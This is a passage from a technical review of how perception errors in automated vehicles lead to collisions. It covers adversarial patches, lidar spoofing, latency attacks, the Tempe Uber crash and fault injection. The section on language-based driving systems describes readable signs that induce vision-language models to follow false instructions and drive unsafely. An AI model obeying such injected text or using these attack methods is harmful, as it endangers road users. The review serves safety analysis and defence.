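The driving computer from Sony Honda Mobility starts a new pass every 100 milliseconds, which gives it 20 passes in two seconds. A hiding attack has to work on all 20, so one that works 90% of the time on each pass succeeds only about 12% of the time. An appearing attack has to work only once, so one that works 10% of the time on each pass succeeds about 88% of the time.

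Successive pictures are not fully independent, however. They show the same sticker in the same light from almost the same place, so a pattern that fools the network once will probably fool it again a tenth of a second later. If all 20 pictures always gave the same result, there would in effect be only one chance to fool the network, and memory would make no difference. Real cases fall somewhere between full independence and identical results. The table shows how much the dependence between pictures matters, and what happens if the car stores a sign only after detecting it three times.

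| Assumption about the 20 chances | Hiding attack, 90% each time | Appearing attack, 10% each time |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four independent groups of five identical results | 66% | 34% |
| All identical | 90% | 10% |
| All independent, but the car needs three detections | 68% | 32% |

The last row shows a trade-off for designers. If a car needs more evidence before it stores a sign, an attacker will find it harder to make the car accept a false sign but easier to hide a real one.

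Wang and colleagues used fewer chances in their analysis. The cars could memorise a sign within a second, and a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds, so the researchers set n between 2 and 5. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97%. They also allowed the success rate to vary with distance, by multiplying the rates for different stretches of road. On that measure, the success rate of the 2018 attack dropped from 57% to 6.6%, the 2019 attack from 87% to 45%, and the 2022 attack from 48% to 5.2%, even though the researchers knew the weights of the networks they were attacking. When they transferred the attacks to six other networks, the average success rate fell from 39% to 13%.

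However correlated the pictures are, a hiding attack cannot succeed more often overall than it does at the distance where it works least often. The 2018 attack succeeded 10% of the time at 5 to 10 metres, so it can succeed at most 10% of the time against a car that never forgets a sign it has detected. But a car that first detects the stop sign at that distance may still be unable to stop in time, since braking hard from 30 mph takes roughly 13 metres. The formula counts such a late detection as a failed attack, so it understates the danger for a car that brakes by itself.

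Memory does not fully explain the rooftop results either. The one car that did not remember stop signs resisted all six attacks on them, while the car that was misled by two attacks did have a memory. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor, and differences between the cars' networks probably matter too. Every combination gave the same result in all three trials, which also suggests that the outcome depended more on the match between pattern and car than on chance differences between individual pictures.

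The researchers did not try appearing attacks on the four cars. They used their formula and tests on research networks to predict that the appearing version of the 2019 attack would succeed 88% of the time against a known network and 64% of the time after transfer to another network.

### Lasers aimed at lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing how long a laser pulse takes to come back. In a spoofing attack, the attacker shines another laser into the sensor, so the measurements are false before they reach any neural network. To inject a false object, the attacker must time fake echoes to fit the sensor's scan, and newer sensors prevent this by varying their own timing. Removing a real object takes less precision, because a rapid stream of pulses can drown out the true echoes. Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting, which varies the gap between paired pulses so that the sensor can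 recognise its own pulses.

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated these attacks only at short range, on targets that were stationary or moving at no more than about 5 km/h. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device that could follow a lidar on a moving car from 110 metres away. They tested it on a private road, where a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

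At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection network in every measurement from 30 to 70 metres away and in 96% of those from 20 to 30 metres. It was less effective within 20 metres. The researchers chose that threshold because a car needs 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time.

Sato and colleagues also designed an attack for sensors with fingerprinting. It hid the pedestrian every time at 40 metres and beyond, but only half the time at 20 to 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements at 20 to 30 metres, so it is hard to tell how much the laser contributed. They attribute the drop at short range mainly to their receiver, which sometimes missed the lidar's own light and failed to trigger the attack.

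The same group then attacked a small self-driving development platform that used an older type of lidar and the open-source driving software Autoware. In normal conditions, the vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car the size of an SUV. Under attack, it failed to detect the inflatable car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In another test, at 15 km/h, the researchers injected a false wall, and the vehicle stopped in front of it and stayed there throughout the attack.

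These tests provide evidence from whole vehicles, but none combined high speed with automated control. They also do not show what would happen to a commercial robotaxi, which has several kinds of sensor and may have its own countermeasures. The Autoware vehicle detected obstacles by grouping nearby lidar points, without a neural network, so better network training would not have helped.

Combining lidar with cameras and radar could help against attacks that hide objects from lidar. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists three conditions for such an attack to cause a collision. The attack has to continue without much interruption, the object has to be close, and the lidar has to outweigh the other sensors when the car combines their data. Sato and colleagues think that combining sensors improves robustness but is far from a sufficient defence today, because Level 4 vehicles rely heavily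 on lidar and the other sensors have weaknesses of their own.

An attacker may be able to fool a lidar without a laser. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary flat mirrors can redirect a lidar's beams, creating phantom obstacles or hiding real ones. The researchers confirmed these optical effects in controlled real-world experiments and showed that the false data could trigger hazardous driving behaviour in Autoware.

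Other attacks target the car's estimate of its own position. Many vehicles locate themselves by matching lidar scans to one another. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made this estimate drift by injecting moving patterns of false points into the scans. Earlier attacks like this often failed in cities and indoors, where scans contain many real features to match, but this one worked there too. The researchers could detect it by comparing the lidar estimate with data from the vehicle's motion sensors.

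Cameras can also misjudge distance. A stereo camera finds the same point in two pictures taken side by side and calculates its distance from how far the point shifts between them. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used repeating patterns to confuse this matching. With one commercial stereo camera, they made an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving setting, half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. They tested higher speeds, up to 40 km/h, only in a simulator.

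### Slowing perception down

A correct answer can still be dangerous if it arrives too late. Most networks take a fairly constant time to process an image, but the steps after the network can take longer when there is more to process. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that latency attacks exploit this variation.

Many detectors first propose several overlapping boxes for each object. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression compares the boxes and keeps the best ones, and its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. The tracker then compares each remaining detection with every object it is already tracking. With M tracked objects and N new detections, this takes M × N comparisons, and matching detections to objects can take even longer. An attacker can overload either step by making the network detect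 thousands of phantom objects. False objects that remain in the tracker also add comparisons for later images.

The reported effects range from negligible to severe, depending largely on where researchers measured them. The table uses figures collected by Gu and colleagues.

| Attack | Where researchers measured it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | Detector on a desktop graphics card | 15.2 ms rose to 41.4 ms, but the detector kept only 18% of its original detections |
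| TrackFlood, modest change | Embedded computer, without a vehicle | Total time rose 1.09 to 1.47 times, with no missed deadlines |
| TrackFlood, large change | Embedded computer, without a vehicle | Total time rose up to 13.5 times, with every deadline missed |
| SlowTrack | Driving simulator | Camera perception became 28.4 times slower, and about 95% of runs ended in a crash |
| SlowPerception | Projected images and a driving simulator | Delay averaged 2.5 seconds, with a 97% collision rate |
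| CP-FREEZER | Vehicle testbed | Processing became over 90 times slower and took more than 3 seconds per frame |

The absolute delay matters more than the multiple. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 36 centimetres during the extra 26 milliseconds from Groundswell, and 35 metres during a delay of 2.5 seconds.

SlowTrack caused crashes more often than earlier attacks, which did so in only about 30% of runs in the same simulator, but it assumes that the attacker can alter the camera's digital image directly. The slowdown also depends on the setup. The tracking step became 454 times slower in the original experiment, whereas in a later test on an embedded computer with a different tracker, its time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, about 43-fold. Tracking accuracy collapsed at the same time, so the attack corrupted the car's picture of the road as well as delaying it.

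SlowPerception comes closer to a street attack, because it projects its images into the scene. Even so, the collisions themselves happened in a simulator.

An independent evaluation by Monteuuis and colleagues, which Gu and colleagues discuss, gives reason for doubt. It covered four attacks with public code, 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes of YOLO, so an attacker would have to know exactly which version and size the car used. Monteuuis and colleagues also concluded that on a graphics processor the attacks could not produce enough boxes to use up a time allowance of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They calculated this from timing curves, without running every attack on every platform. They also looked only at the clean-up step, and the tracker remains a separate weak point.

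Some newer detectors have no clean-up step. *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that an attack can slow the tracker instead. The detector's running time barely changed under attack, because it always processes a fixed number of possible objects. A pattern designed to work on many pictures slowed the tracker with changes of at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but the whole chain still met its 33-millisecond deadline. It missed the deadline only when the researchers allowed changes four times as large.

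*CP-FREEZER* (2025), the source of the vehicle testbed result in the table, describes an attack on cars that combine their own sensor data with data from nearby vehicles. The attacker sends manipulated data to the car by radio. The attack succeeded in every test on the vehicle, but it does not affect cars that do not accept such data.

### Driving systems that use language

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which produce text from images, such as a description of the scene and a recommended action. Their developers hope the models' broad knowledge will help in rare situations that the driving data do not cover. These models can also interpret words that appear in an image, which gives attackers new ways to mislead them.

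Fernandez and colleagues attacked three of these systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, the car approached a crossing at 30 km/h while a pedestrian walked across, and the attack pattern filled an advertising panel on a bus shelter. In the other, the pattern was on a billboard beside a motorway and was meant to make the car, travelling at 85 km/h, turn towards a concrete barrier.

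Across the two scenarios, the systems recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of pictures, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The failures lasted six to eight sampled pictures in a row on average, or three to four seconds at two pictures a second, so smoothing over a few pictures would not have removed them. The results cover only recommendations, so they do not show how many simulated cars hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

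Burbano and colleagues used readable signs instead of abstract patterns. They searched for wording and colours that would make a vision-language model follow a false instruction. Some plain signs with similar messages had no effect. On driving images that had not been used to design the signs, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the unsafe answer 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one. A system built on InternVL, an open model, gave the unsafe answer 51% of the time with a sign, but already did so 33% of the time without one.

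They then printed the signs and tested them indoors with a small robot car. Another robot blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed 88% of the time when the sign was on the other robot and 93% when the sign stood to the side, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL gave that command 54% and 42% of the time, compared with 17% without a sign. In one case, GPT-4o's output listed a collision as a possible result of moving forward but gave the sign as evidence that it was safe to go.

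A car has to obey road workers who hold up signs, so it can't ignore all written instructions and needs to judge whether each one makes sense in the situation. Burbano and colleagues attribute InternVL's lower rates to its weaker text recognition compared with GPT-4o, so those rates do not show that InternVL is safer. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model might judge instructions better or might only read the signs more accurately.

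Planners that go straight from sensor data to a trajectory, without producing text, are vulnerable too. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested a patch against four such planners on a recorded drive. By the study's own measure, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against all four. The collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of them and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. A random pattern also scored 100% on one planner without changing its collision rate, so the success measure alone is a poor guide to safety. The collision rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that they are based on very few cases.

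Larger benchmarks may make such comparisons more reliable. For lidar, *ATLAS* (2026) provides more than 460,000 altered scans from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, recorded in Waymo's public data. The scans imitate attacks that researchers have carried out with real lasers, including how the attacks develop over time. Developers can test detection networks on the same scans, but the scans don't change in response to the car's actions.

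### Has an attack caused a crash in public traffic?

None of this research reports a crash on a public road that investigators attributed to an adversarial input. The experiments took place in simulators and laboratories, on a rooftop and on private roads. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such crash has happened, because an attack may leave few traces. Someone can remove a sticker or a sign within minutes, and witnesses cannot see an infrared laser.

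Saved sensor data would be the best evidence. Rerunning the network on a healthy computer cannot distinguish an attack from an ordinary weakness of the network, so investigators would have to look for the cause in the scene itself, such as an unauthorized pattern on a sign. Sato and colleagues point out that their lidar removal attacks leave a distinctive scatter of random points, which should not be hard to detect. But investigators could look for this scatter only if the car had kept its raw measurements and not just the final list of objects.

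## When does a wrong perception become a collision?

A wrong perception becomes a collision when it lasts until the car no longer has room to stop or steer away. Missing a pedestrian for half a second may do no harm when the pedestrian is 100 metres away but can be fatal at 30 metres. The kind of error also matters, because a missed object can keep the car from braking at all, while a wrong label may not change what the car does.

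### Stopping distance and safety potential

Jha and colleagues define the stopping distance, d_stop, as the distance a car travels before it comes to rest while braking at the hardest comfortable rate. On a straight road, a car with speed v and deceleration a needs

d_stop = v² / (2a)

The distance d_safe is the farthest the car can travel without hitting anything. The difference between the two is the safety potential:

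δ = d_safe − d_stop

Jha and colleagues calculate δ both along the road and sideways, and the car is safe only while both are positive. They count the lane boundaries as objects, so a car that drifts out of its lane is also unsafe.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s², and has an obstacle 40 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is 400 / 12 = 33.3 metres, so δ is 6.7 metres. If it brakes at once, it stops with about 7 metres to spare. If perception finds the obstacle one second late, the car covers 20 metres before it starts to brake and has only 20 left. It then hits the obstacle at

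√(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) = √160 ≈ 12.6 m/s

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | Stops 6.7 m short of the obstacle |
| 0.33 s | 33.3 m | Stops just as it reaches the obstacle |
| 0.5 s | 30 m | Hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 1 s | 20 m | Hits it at 12.6 m/s (46 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | Hits it at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |

The margin lasts a third of a second, and normal processing uses most of it. At this speed, the car travels 5.9 metres during the Sony Honda computer's 296 milliseconds of processing. Any delay from a perception error adds to that.

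At 10 m/s, the same car needs only 8.3 metres to stop, so it could fail to detect the obstacle for about three seconds and still stop in time. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) reports the same effect in a simple model of a car approaching a pedestrian. The car speeds up by one step whenever its network classifies the road as empty and slows down by one step when the network detects an object. At low speed, the network classifies the road many times before the car reaches the pedestrian, so it has to be wrong several times in a row before the car builds up speed. A fast car travels further between classifications and has fewer chances to recover from an error.

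Other drivers can also reduce the margin. In a motorway example from Jha and colleagues, another car's lane change cuts δ from 20 metres to 2, so a much smaller error can then cause a crash.

### Missed, late and misplaced objects

When perception misses an object, the planner uses too large a value of d_safe. The car may then calculate a comfortable margin when its true margin is already negative, and so fail to brake. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of automated vehicles for which investigation reports were available. In three of them, the system failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash attenuator, the cushion in front of a roadside barrier. The fourth was the Tempe crash described below. Four crashes are too few to show how common each kind of error is, but they are why Bansal and colleagues concentrated on missed objects.

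A late detection is a missed object that perception eventually finds, and the table above shows what the delay costs.

The direction of a position error matters more than its size. Suppose an obstacle is 30 metres away but perception puts it at 40. The car in the example would calculate a δ of 6.7 metres when the true value is −3.3. If perception underestimates the distance instead, the car brakes too early, which is a nuisance but does not make it hit the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues therefore ask for a strict limit on how far a system can overestimate distance. If designers know the overestimate never exceeds 3 metres, they can subtract 3 metres from every measurement and keep the safety guarantee.

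### When the wrong class matters

If a network labels a car as a truck, the planner still has a large object in the right place and keeps clear of it. If the network labels a child as a plastic bag, the position may be just as accurate, but the planner may treat the child as something the car can safely drive over. Labeling a bag as a child makes the car brake hard unnecessarily.

*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) ranks such confusions on a scale of one to four:

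| What is really there | What the network reports | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Nothing | 4 |
| Vehicle | Nothing | 3 |
| Pedestrian | Vehicle | 2 |
| Vehicle | Pedestrian | 1 |
| Nothing | Pedestrian or vehicle | 1 |

The two worst errors in this ranking, which is based on judgement rather than crash statistics, are both missed objects. The ranking can also be used to sort the effects of hardware faults. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes injecting faults into a network that sorted traffic-camera images into 11 classes. The researchers counted a wrong answer as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to vehicle or from vehicle to background.

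Faults in the weights mostly made the network output "car", which was usually not critical. The most common critical error was mistaking a pedestrian for a car, which made up about a fifth of the critical cases. With a single fault in an activation, the most common critical error was mistaking a pedestrian for background, at about a tenth. Counting wrong answers would give all these errors equal weight.

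Bansal and colleagues go further and argue that a car does not need to know an obstacle's class to avoid hitting it. The car has to stay out of the union of the areas that the M obstacles occupy, O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M, and this condition does not depend on which area belongs to a truck and which to a pedestrian. The car needs to know the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle and the line on the road that it must not cross. An obstacle's height matters only in deciding whether the car can pass underneath, as it can with an overhead sign.

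This argument covers collisions with objects the car can already detect in its way. It does not cover stop signs, which require the car to stop even when nothing is in its way. Sign errors also vary in severity. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) rates every confusion between signs from 0 to 2. Reading a 20 km/h limit as 30 scores 1, while reading it as 120 scores 2. According to *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023), most confusions between categories that traffic law treats differently lead the car directly to break a rule, and only two err on the safe side.

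Knowing an object's class also helps a car predict how the object will move. A parked car and a pedestrian at the kerb may be equally far away, but only the pedestrian is likely to move into the road. Bansal and colleagues accept that class is useful for prediction and planning. The crash in Tempe shows the danger of relying on it too heavily for prediction.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, and it was approaching at about 45 mph, or 20 m/s. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's logs. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*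 (2019) gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
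| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The radar detected Herzberg when the car was still about 107 metres away, but the trouble began when the software labelled her. The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its track, the record of its earlier positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane, and that anything labelled "other" was stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the track and started a new one.

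A continuous track would have shown that Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the software treated her as travelling along the adjacent lane.

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because Uber's software did not, by default, predict that pedestrians would cross the road outside a crossing. It could predict such a path only from a pedestrian's observed movement, and only if the label stayed the same.

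At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, it calculated that this was no longer possible and that it would have to brake harder than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such emergencies, called action suppression. During the pause, the system withheld braking while it checked the alarm and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. Uber added the pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the pause began.

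When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s², it would have needed about 29 metres to stop, so its true safety potential, δ, was about 45 metres. By 1.2 seconds before the collision, the recorded speeds imply that it had about 22 metres left and needed about 27.

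In addition, the software could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which was more than the time remaining.

Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. In the simulations, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked ideally, but in tests on a closed track, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed down considerably.

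The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

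The crash resulted from failures of design and supervision, not from a hardware fault or an attack. The system reported no sensor or computer failure during the trip, and nothing in the investigation points to tampering. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "a cascade of poor design decisions".

The Tempe case is still relevant to hardware faults and attacks because the prediction software received only labels and positions. If a corrupted weight or a printed pattern had changed the labels in the same way, the software would still have discarded the track.

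Uber later changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changed, and removed action suppression. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. According to Uber, that version recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also contained other improvements, so the replay does not show how much each change contributed.

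### Injecting perception errors directly

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares different kinds of error under the same conditions by inserting them between the perception and control software of a simulated car. The study simulates only the false information that a hardware fault or an adversarial input might produce, not the fault or the input itself.

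The car had to cross a junction without traffic lights while five other vehicles, travelling at up to 54 km/h, had the right of way. Its control software looked for a gap in the traffic and adjusted the car's speed to reach the junction at the right moment. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them, all with ordinary sensor noise.

Injected errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision. The published figures imply that the car crashed in about 1.3% of runs without injected errors and 3.9% of runs with them. The odds ratios in the table compare runs with each kind of error to runs without injected errors.

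| Error | What the researchers changed | Odds ratio for a collision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Removed one vehicle | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) |
| Blind region | Removed all vehicles in a sector 40° to 60° wide | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) |
| Wrong direction | Rotated positions by 5° to 25° | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) |
| False object | Added a vehicle | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) |
| Late information | Delayed data by 0.29 or 0.58 seconds | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) |
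| Wrong distance | Changed distances by up to 100% | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) |

Failing to detect an object was the most dangerous error, which fits the severity ranking and the fatal crashes above. The result for wrong distances is too uncertain to show whether they raised the risk. The study did not test wrong classes, since every object was a vehicle.

Individual errors differed widely from the averages. Rotating positions by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while none of the rotations to the left had a clear effect. A delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds, but one of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect. Removing or adding the first vehicle in the row raised the odds sixfold, whereas doing the same with the third reduced them to about a quarter of the normal level. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these differences mainly to the layout of the junction and the timing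 of the traffic, so another junction could produce a different ranking.

Duration also mattered. Intermittent errors raised the odds by a factor of 2.34, compared with 3.86 for errors set to last the whole run. The second figure probably understates the danger, because on average only about 18% of the runs assigned a lasting error should have contained one. The simulation randomly included or omitted the error once, at the start of each run, with a probability of inclusion between 1% and 50%.

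This also casts doubt on the study's finding that injected errors reduced the average closest distance to another vehicle from 8.62 to 7.02 metres. In the runs with lasting errors, the average fell by 1.73 metres. If the runs in which no error occurred were like the normal ones, the distance in the runs with errors would have had to fall by an average of more than 9 metres, which is more than the original 8.62. Something else probably differed between the two sets of runs. The collision figures look more plausible, because the odds of a collision did not clearly change when errors had a probability of 1% or 5% and rose to 8.53 times the normal level at 50%.

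### Braking for nothing

When a car detects an object that does not exist, the main danger is that it brakes hard and the vehicle behind runs into it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 6 m/s² for a false object. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first with a speed difference of 9 m/s (32 km/h). Avoiding the collision would have required a gap of 30 metres.

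The junction simulation did not measure this danger, because its only other traffic was on the crossing road. Uber's records for the 18 months before the Tempe crash list 37 crashes and other incidents involving its test cars while they were driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. Rear-end crashes have many causes, so this number does not show how many followed a false alarm.

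A small position error can have the same effect as a false object. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes a simulation in which two cars shared sensor data and one of them falsified its own position by no more than half a metre. The false position made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the other car's lane. The deceived car braked unnecessarily on 9 of the 12 roads where it drove normally without the false data.

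Designers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for more evidence, but a real obstacle gets closer while it waits. Uber's one-second pause was an extreme case, and a car moving at 20 m/s travels 20 metres in that time. Designers can instead make the network report a pedestrian at the slightest sign of one, so it misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms. In the mathematical model from 2021, this made the car more likely to stop when nobody was there.

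Uber told the NTSB that needless hard braking had not increased after it removed action suppression. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, the car can stop in less than a third of the distance it needs at 45 mph, and it has more time to check an alarm before it must brake hard.

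## How often do hardware faults lead to crashes in driving tests?

In simulated driving, random hardware faults rarely lead to a crash, but faults that researchers select for their effect often do. In a 2019 study by Jha and colleagues, thousands of random faults caused no hazard, while 460 of 561 selected faults caused one. In later experiments on another driving program, collision rates ranged from zero to 85.5%. These figures are not directly comparable because the researchers corrupted different parts of the system for different lengths of time, and some searched for the worst fault they could find.

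### Thousands of random faults without a hazard

Tests on a single neural network show how often a flipped bit changes its output, but not how the car then behaves. Jha and colleagues therefore ran closed-loop tests, in which the software's commands move a simulated car and so change what its sensors detect next. They used their tool, DriveFI, to test two complete driving systems: NVIDIA's DriveAV on three motorway routes and Baidu's open-source Apollo 3.0 on three city routes. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within one metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of its lane.

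In 2,400 of the random tests, the tool flipped bits in the result of a randomly chosen instruction on the graphics processor. These tests all used NVIDIA's system because the tool was incompatible with the driver software that Apollo needed. About 1.93% of the flips silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the driving software crash or hang. None led to a hazard, and neither did any of the other random tests, which included random changes to the outputs of software modules and brought the total to about 5,000.

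None of the 2,400 runs produced a hazard, but the true hazard rate could still be as high as about 0.12%, at 95% confidence. Only about 46 of those runs had a wrong command, so up to 6% of such silent errors could still be hazardous.

About 176 runs ended in a crash or hang, nearly four times as many as had silent errors. The researchers expected a backup system to take over in those cases but did not test one, so the finding of no hazards depends partly on that assumption.

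### Why most errors faded

Most of the wrong values disappeared before they could move the car far, because the driving software received new sensor data 7.5 times a second and each new calculation replaced the corrupted one. The system mislabeled some objects for up to eight frames in a row, or about a second, before correcting itself.

Filtering also helped. Driving systems usually compare each new measurement with a prediction based on earlier ones. The standard method, a Kalman filter, combines the two:

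new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the new measurement counts. Suppose the filter predicts that the vehicle ahead is 40 metres away, a fault changes the measurement to 100 metres, and K is 0.2. The new estimate is 52 metres. If the following measurements are correct, the 12-metre error shrinks by a fifth with each picture and drops below 4 metres after five pictures. The filter reduces the error from 60 metres to 12 but makes it last longer. If the fault repeats, the estimate climbs towards 100 metres, so filtering gives little protection against a lasting fault.

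After planning, a controller smooths the commands so that the throttle, brakes and steering do not change abruptly. Combining sensors also helped, since lidar data could make up for an error in the camera data. NVIDIA's system also had a separate network that looked for free road surface. When the researchers deleted an obstacle from the data, this system was less affected than Apollo, which had no such network.

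Even when a wrong command reached the car, the car usually had time to correct it. In one test, the researchers falsified the throttle command for 30 pictures in a row, about four seconds, and the car later braked to lose the extra speed. In another run with 30 false throttle commands, the fault came at a worse moment and the car could not stop in time. Most moments were less critical, and in typical fault-free runs the car stayed at least 16 metres from any obstacle on one of NVIDIA's routes and 11 metres on one of Apollo's.

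### Searching for the worst moment

To find the rare faults that matter, Jha and colleagues built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the system's variables influence one another. It links the perceived objects, the planned and final commands, and the car's motion over three successive time steps. They trained it on simulated drives with and without random faults.

The search starts from a recording of a fault-free drive. For each picture, the model replaces one variable with a wrong value, such as full throttle or a missing obstacle, and predicts the car's speed, position and direction one step later. From these the program calculates the safety potential δ, the distance available minus the distance needed to stop. It keeps a fault f if

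δ > 0 without f, and δ ≤ 0 with f

The model treats the wrong value as imposed from outside, not as an ordinary observation. Hard braking in normal driving usually means there is an obstacle ahead, so without this distinction the model would wrongly infer an obstacle when a fault causes the braking.

The search covered 41 kinds of fault in each of 7,200 scenes (single camera pictures) from Apollo's three routes, or about 295,000 combinations. It selected 561 of them in four hours, and simulating those took another 54 hours. Simulating every combination for even one route would have taken 615 days. Of the 561 selected faults, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, and all 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

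The search found no critical faults on one route, where nobody else was in the car's lane. On the other two, the critical moments came when a pedestrian first entered the system's list of objects, when the car started to brake, and in bends with no vehicle ahead to follow. The most frequent targets were the throttle command (24% of the selected faults), the input to the controller (18%) and the obstacle's class after the system had combined its sensor data (15%). The search never targeted the class reported by the camera alone, probably because the other sensors would have compensated.

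Jha and colleagues describe 95% of the hazards as accidents involving a pedestrian. However, their threshold was a gap of less than one metre, and the median closest gap was 0.32 metres, so some of these accidents may have been near misses.

About one in 640 of the 295,000 combinations is known to be dangerous, so a few hundred random trials could easily miss them all. This largely explains why random testing found nothing. All the bit flips were made in NVIDIA's system, whereas the search used only Apollo and wrote extreme values directly into its modules' outputs. The study therefore does not show that a flipped bit could produce any of the 460 dangerous values.

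### Faults that stay in the weights

Jha and colleagues did not corrupt stored weights because they assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues tested corrupted weights in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024). Before each run, they flipped two bits in a single 32-bit weight. New sensor data does not clear such an error, so it remained for the whole drive.

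Two programs drove a simulated car along a curved road in cloudy weather. Learning by Cheating is a research program that drives without supervision, using a front camera and a network that outputs five points for the car to follow. OpenPilot, from comma.ai, is a Level 2 driver-assistance program that works in more than 250 production car models.

OpenPilot's network has 5.8 million weights, so there are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in one of them. The researchers tried 1,000 random flips in each program. They also ranked the weights by importance:

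I = (g × w)²

Here w is the weight and g is its gradient, which measures how sensitive the network's error is to small changes in that weight. The product g × w estimates how much the error would change if the weight became zero. The researchers then repeated the tests on the 500 and the 50 most important weights.

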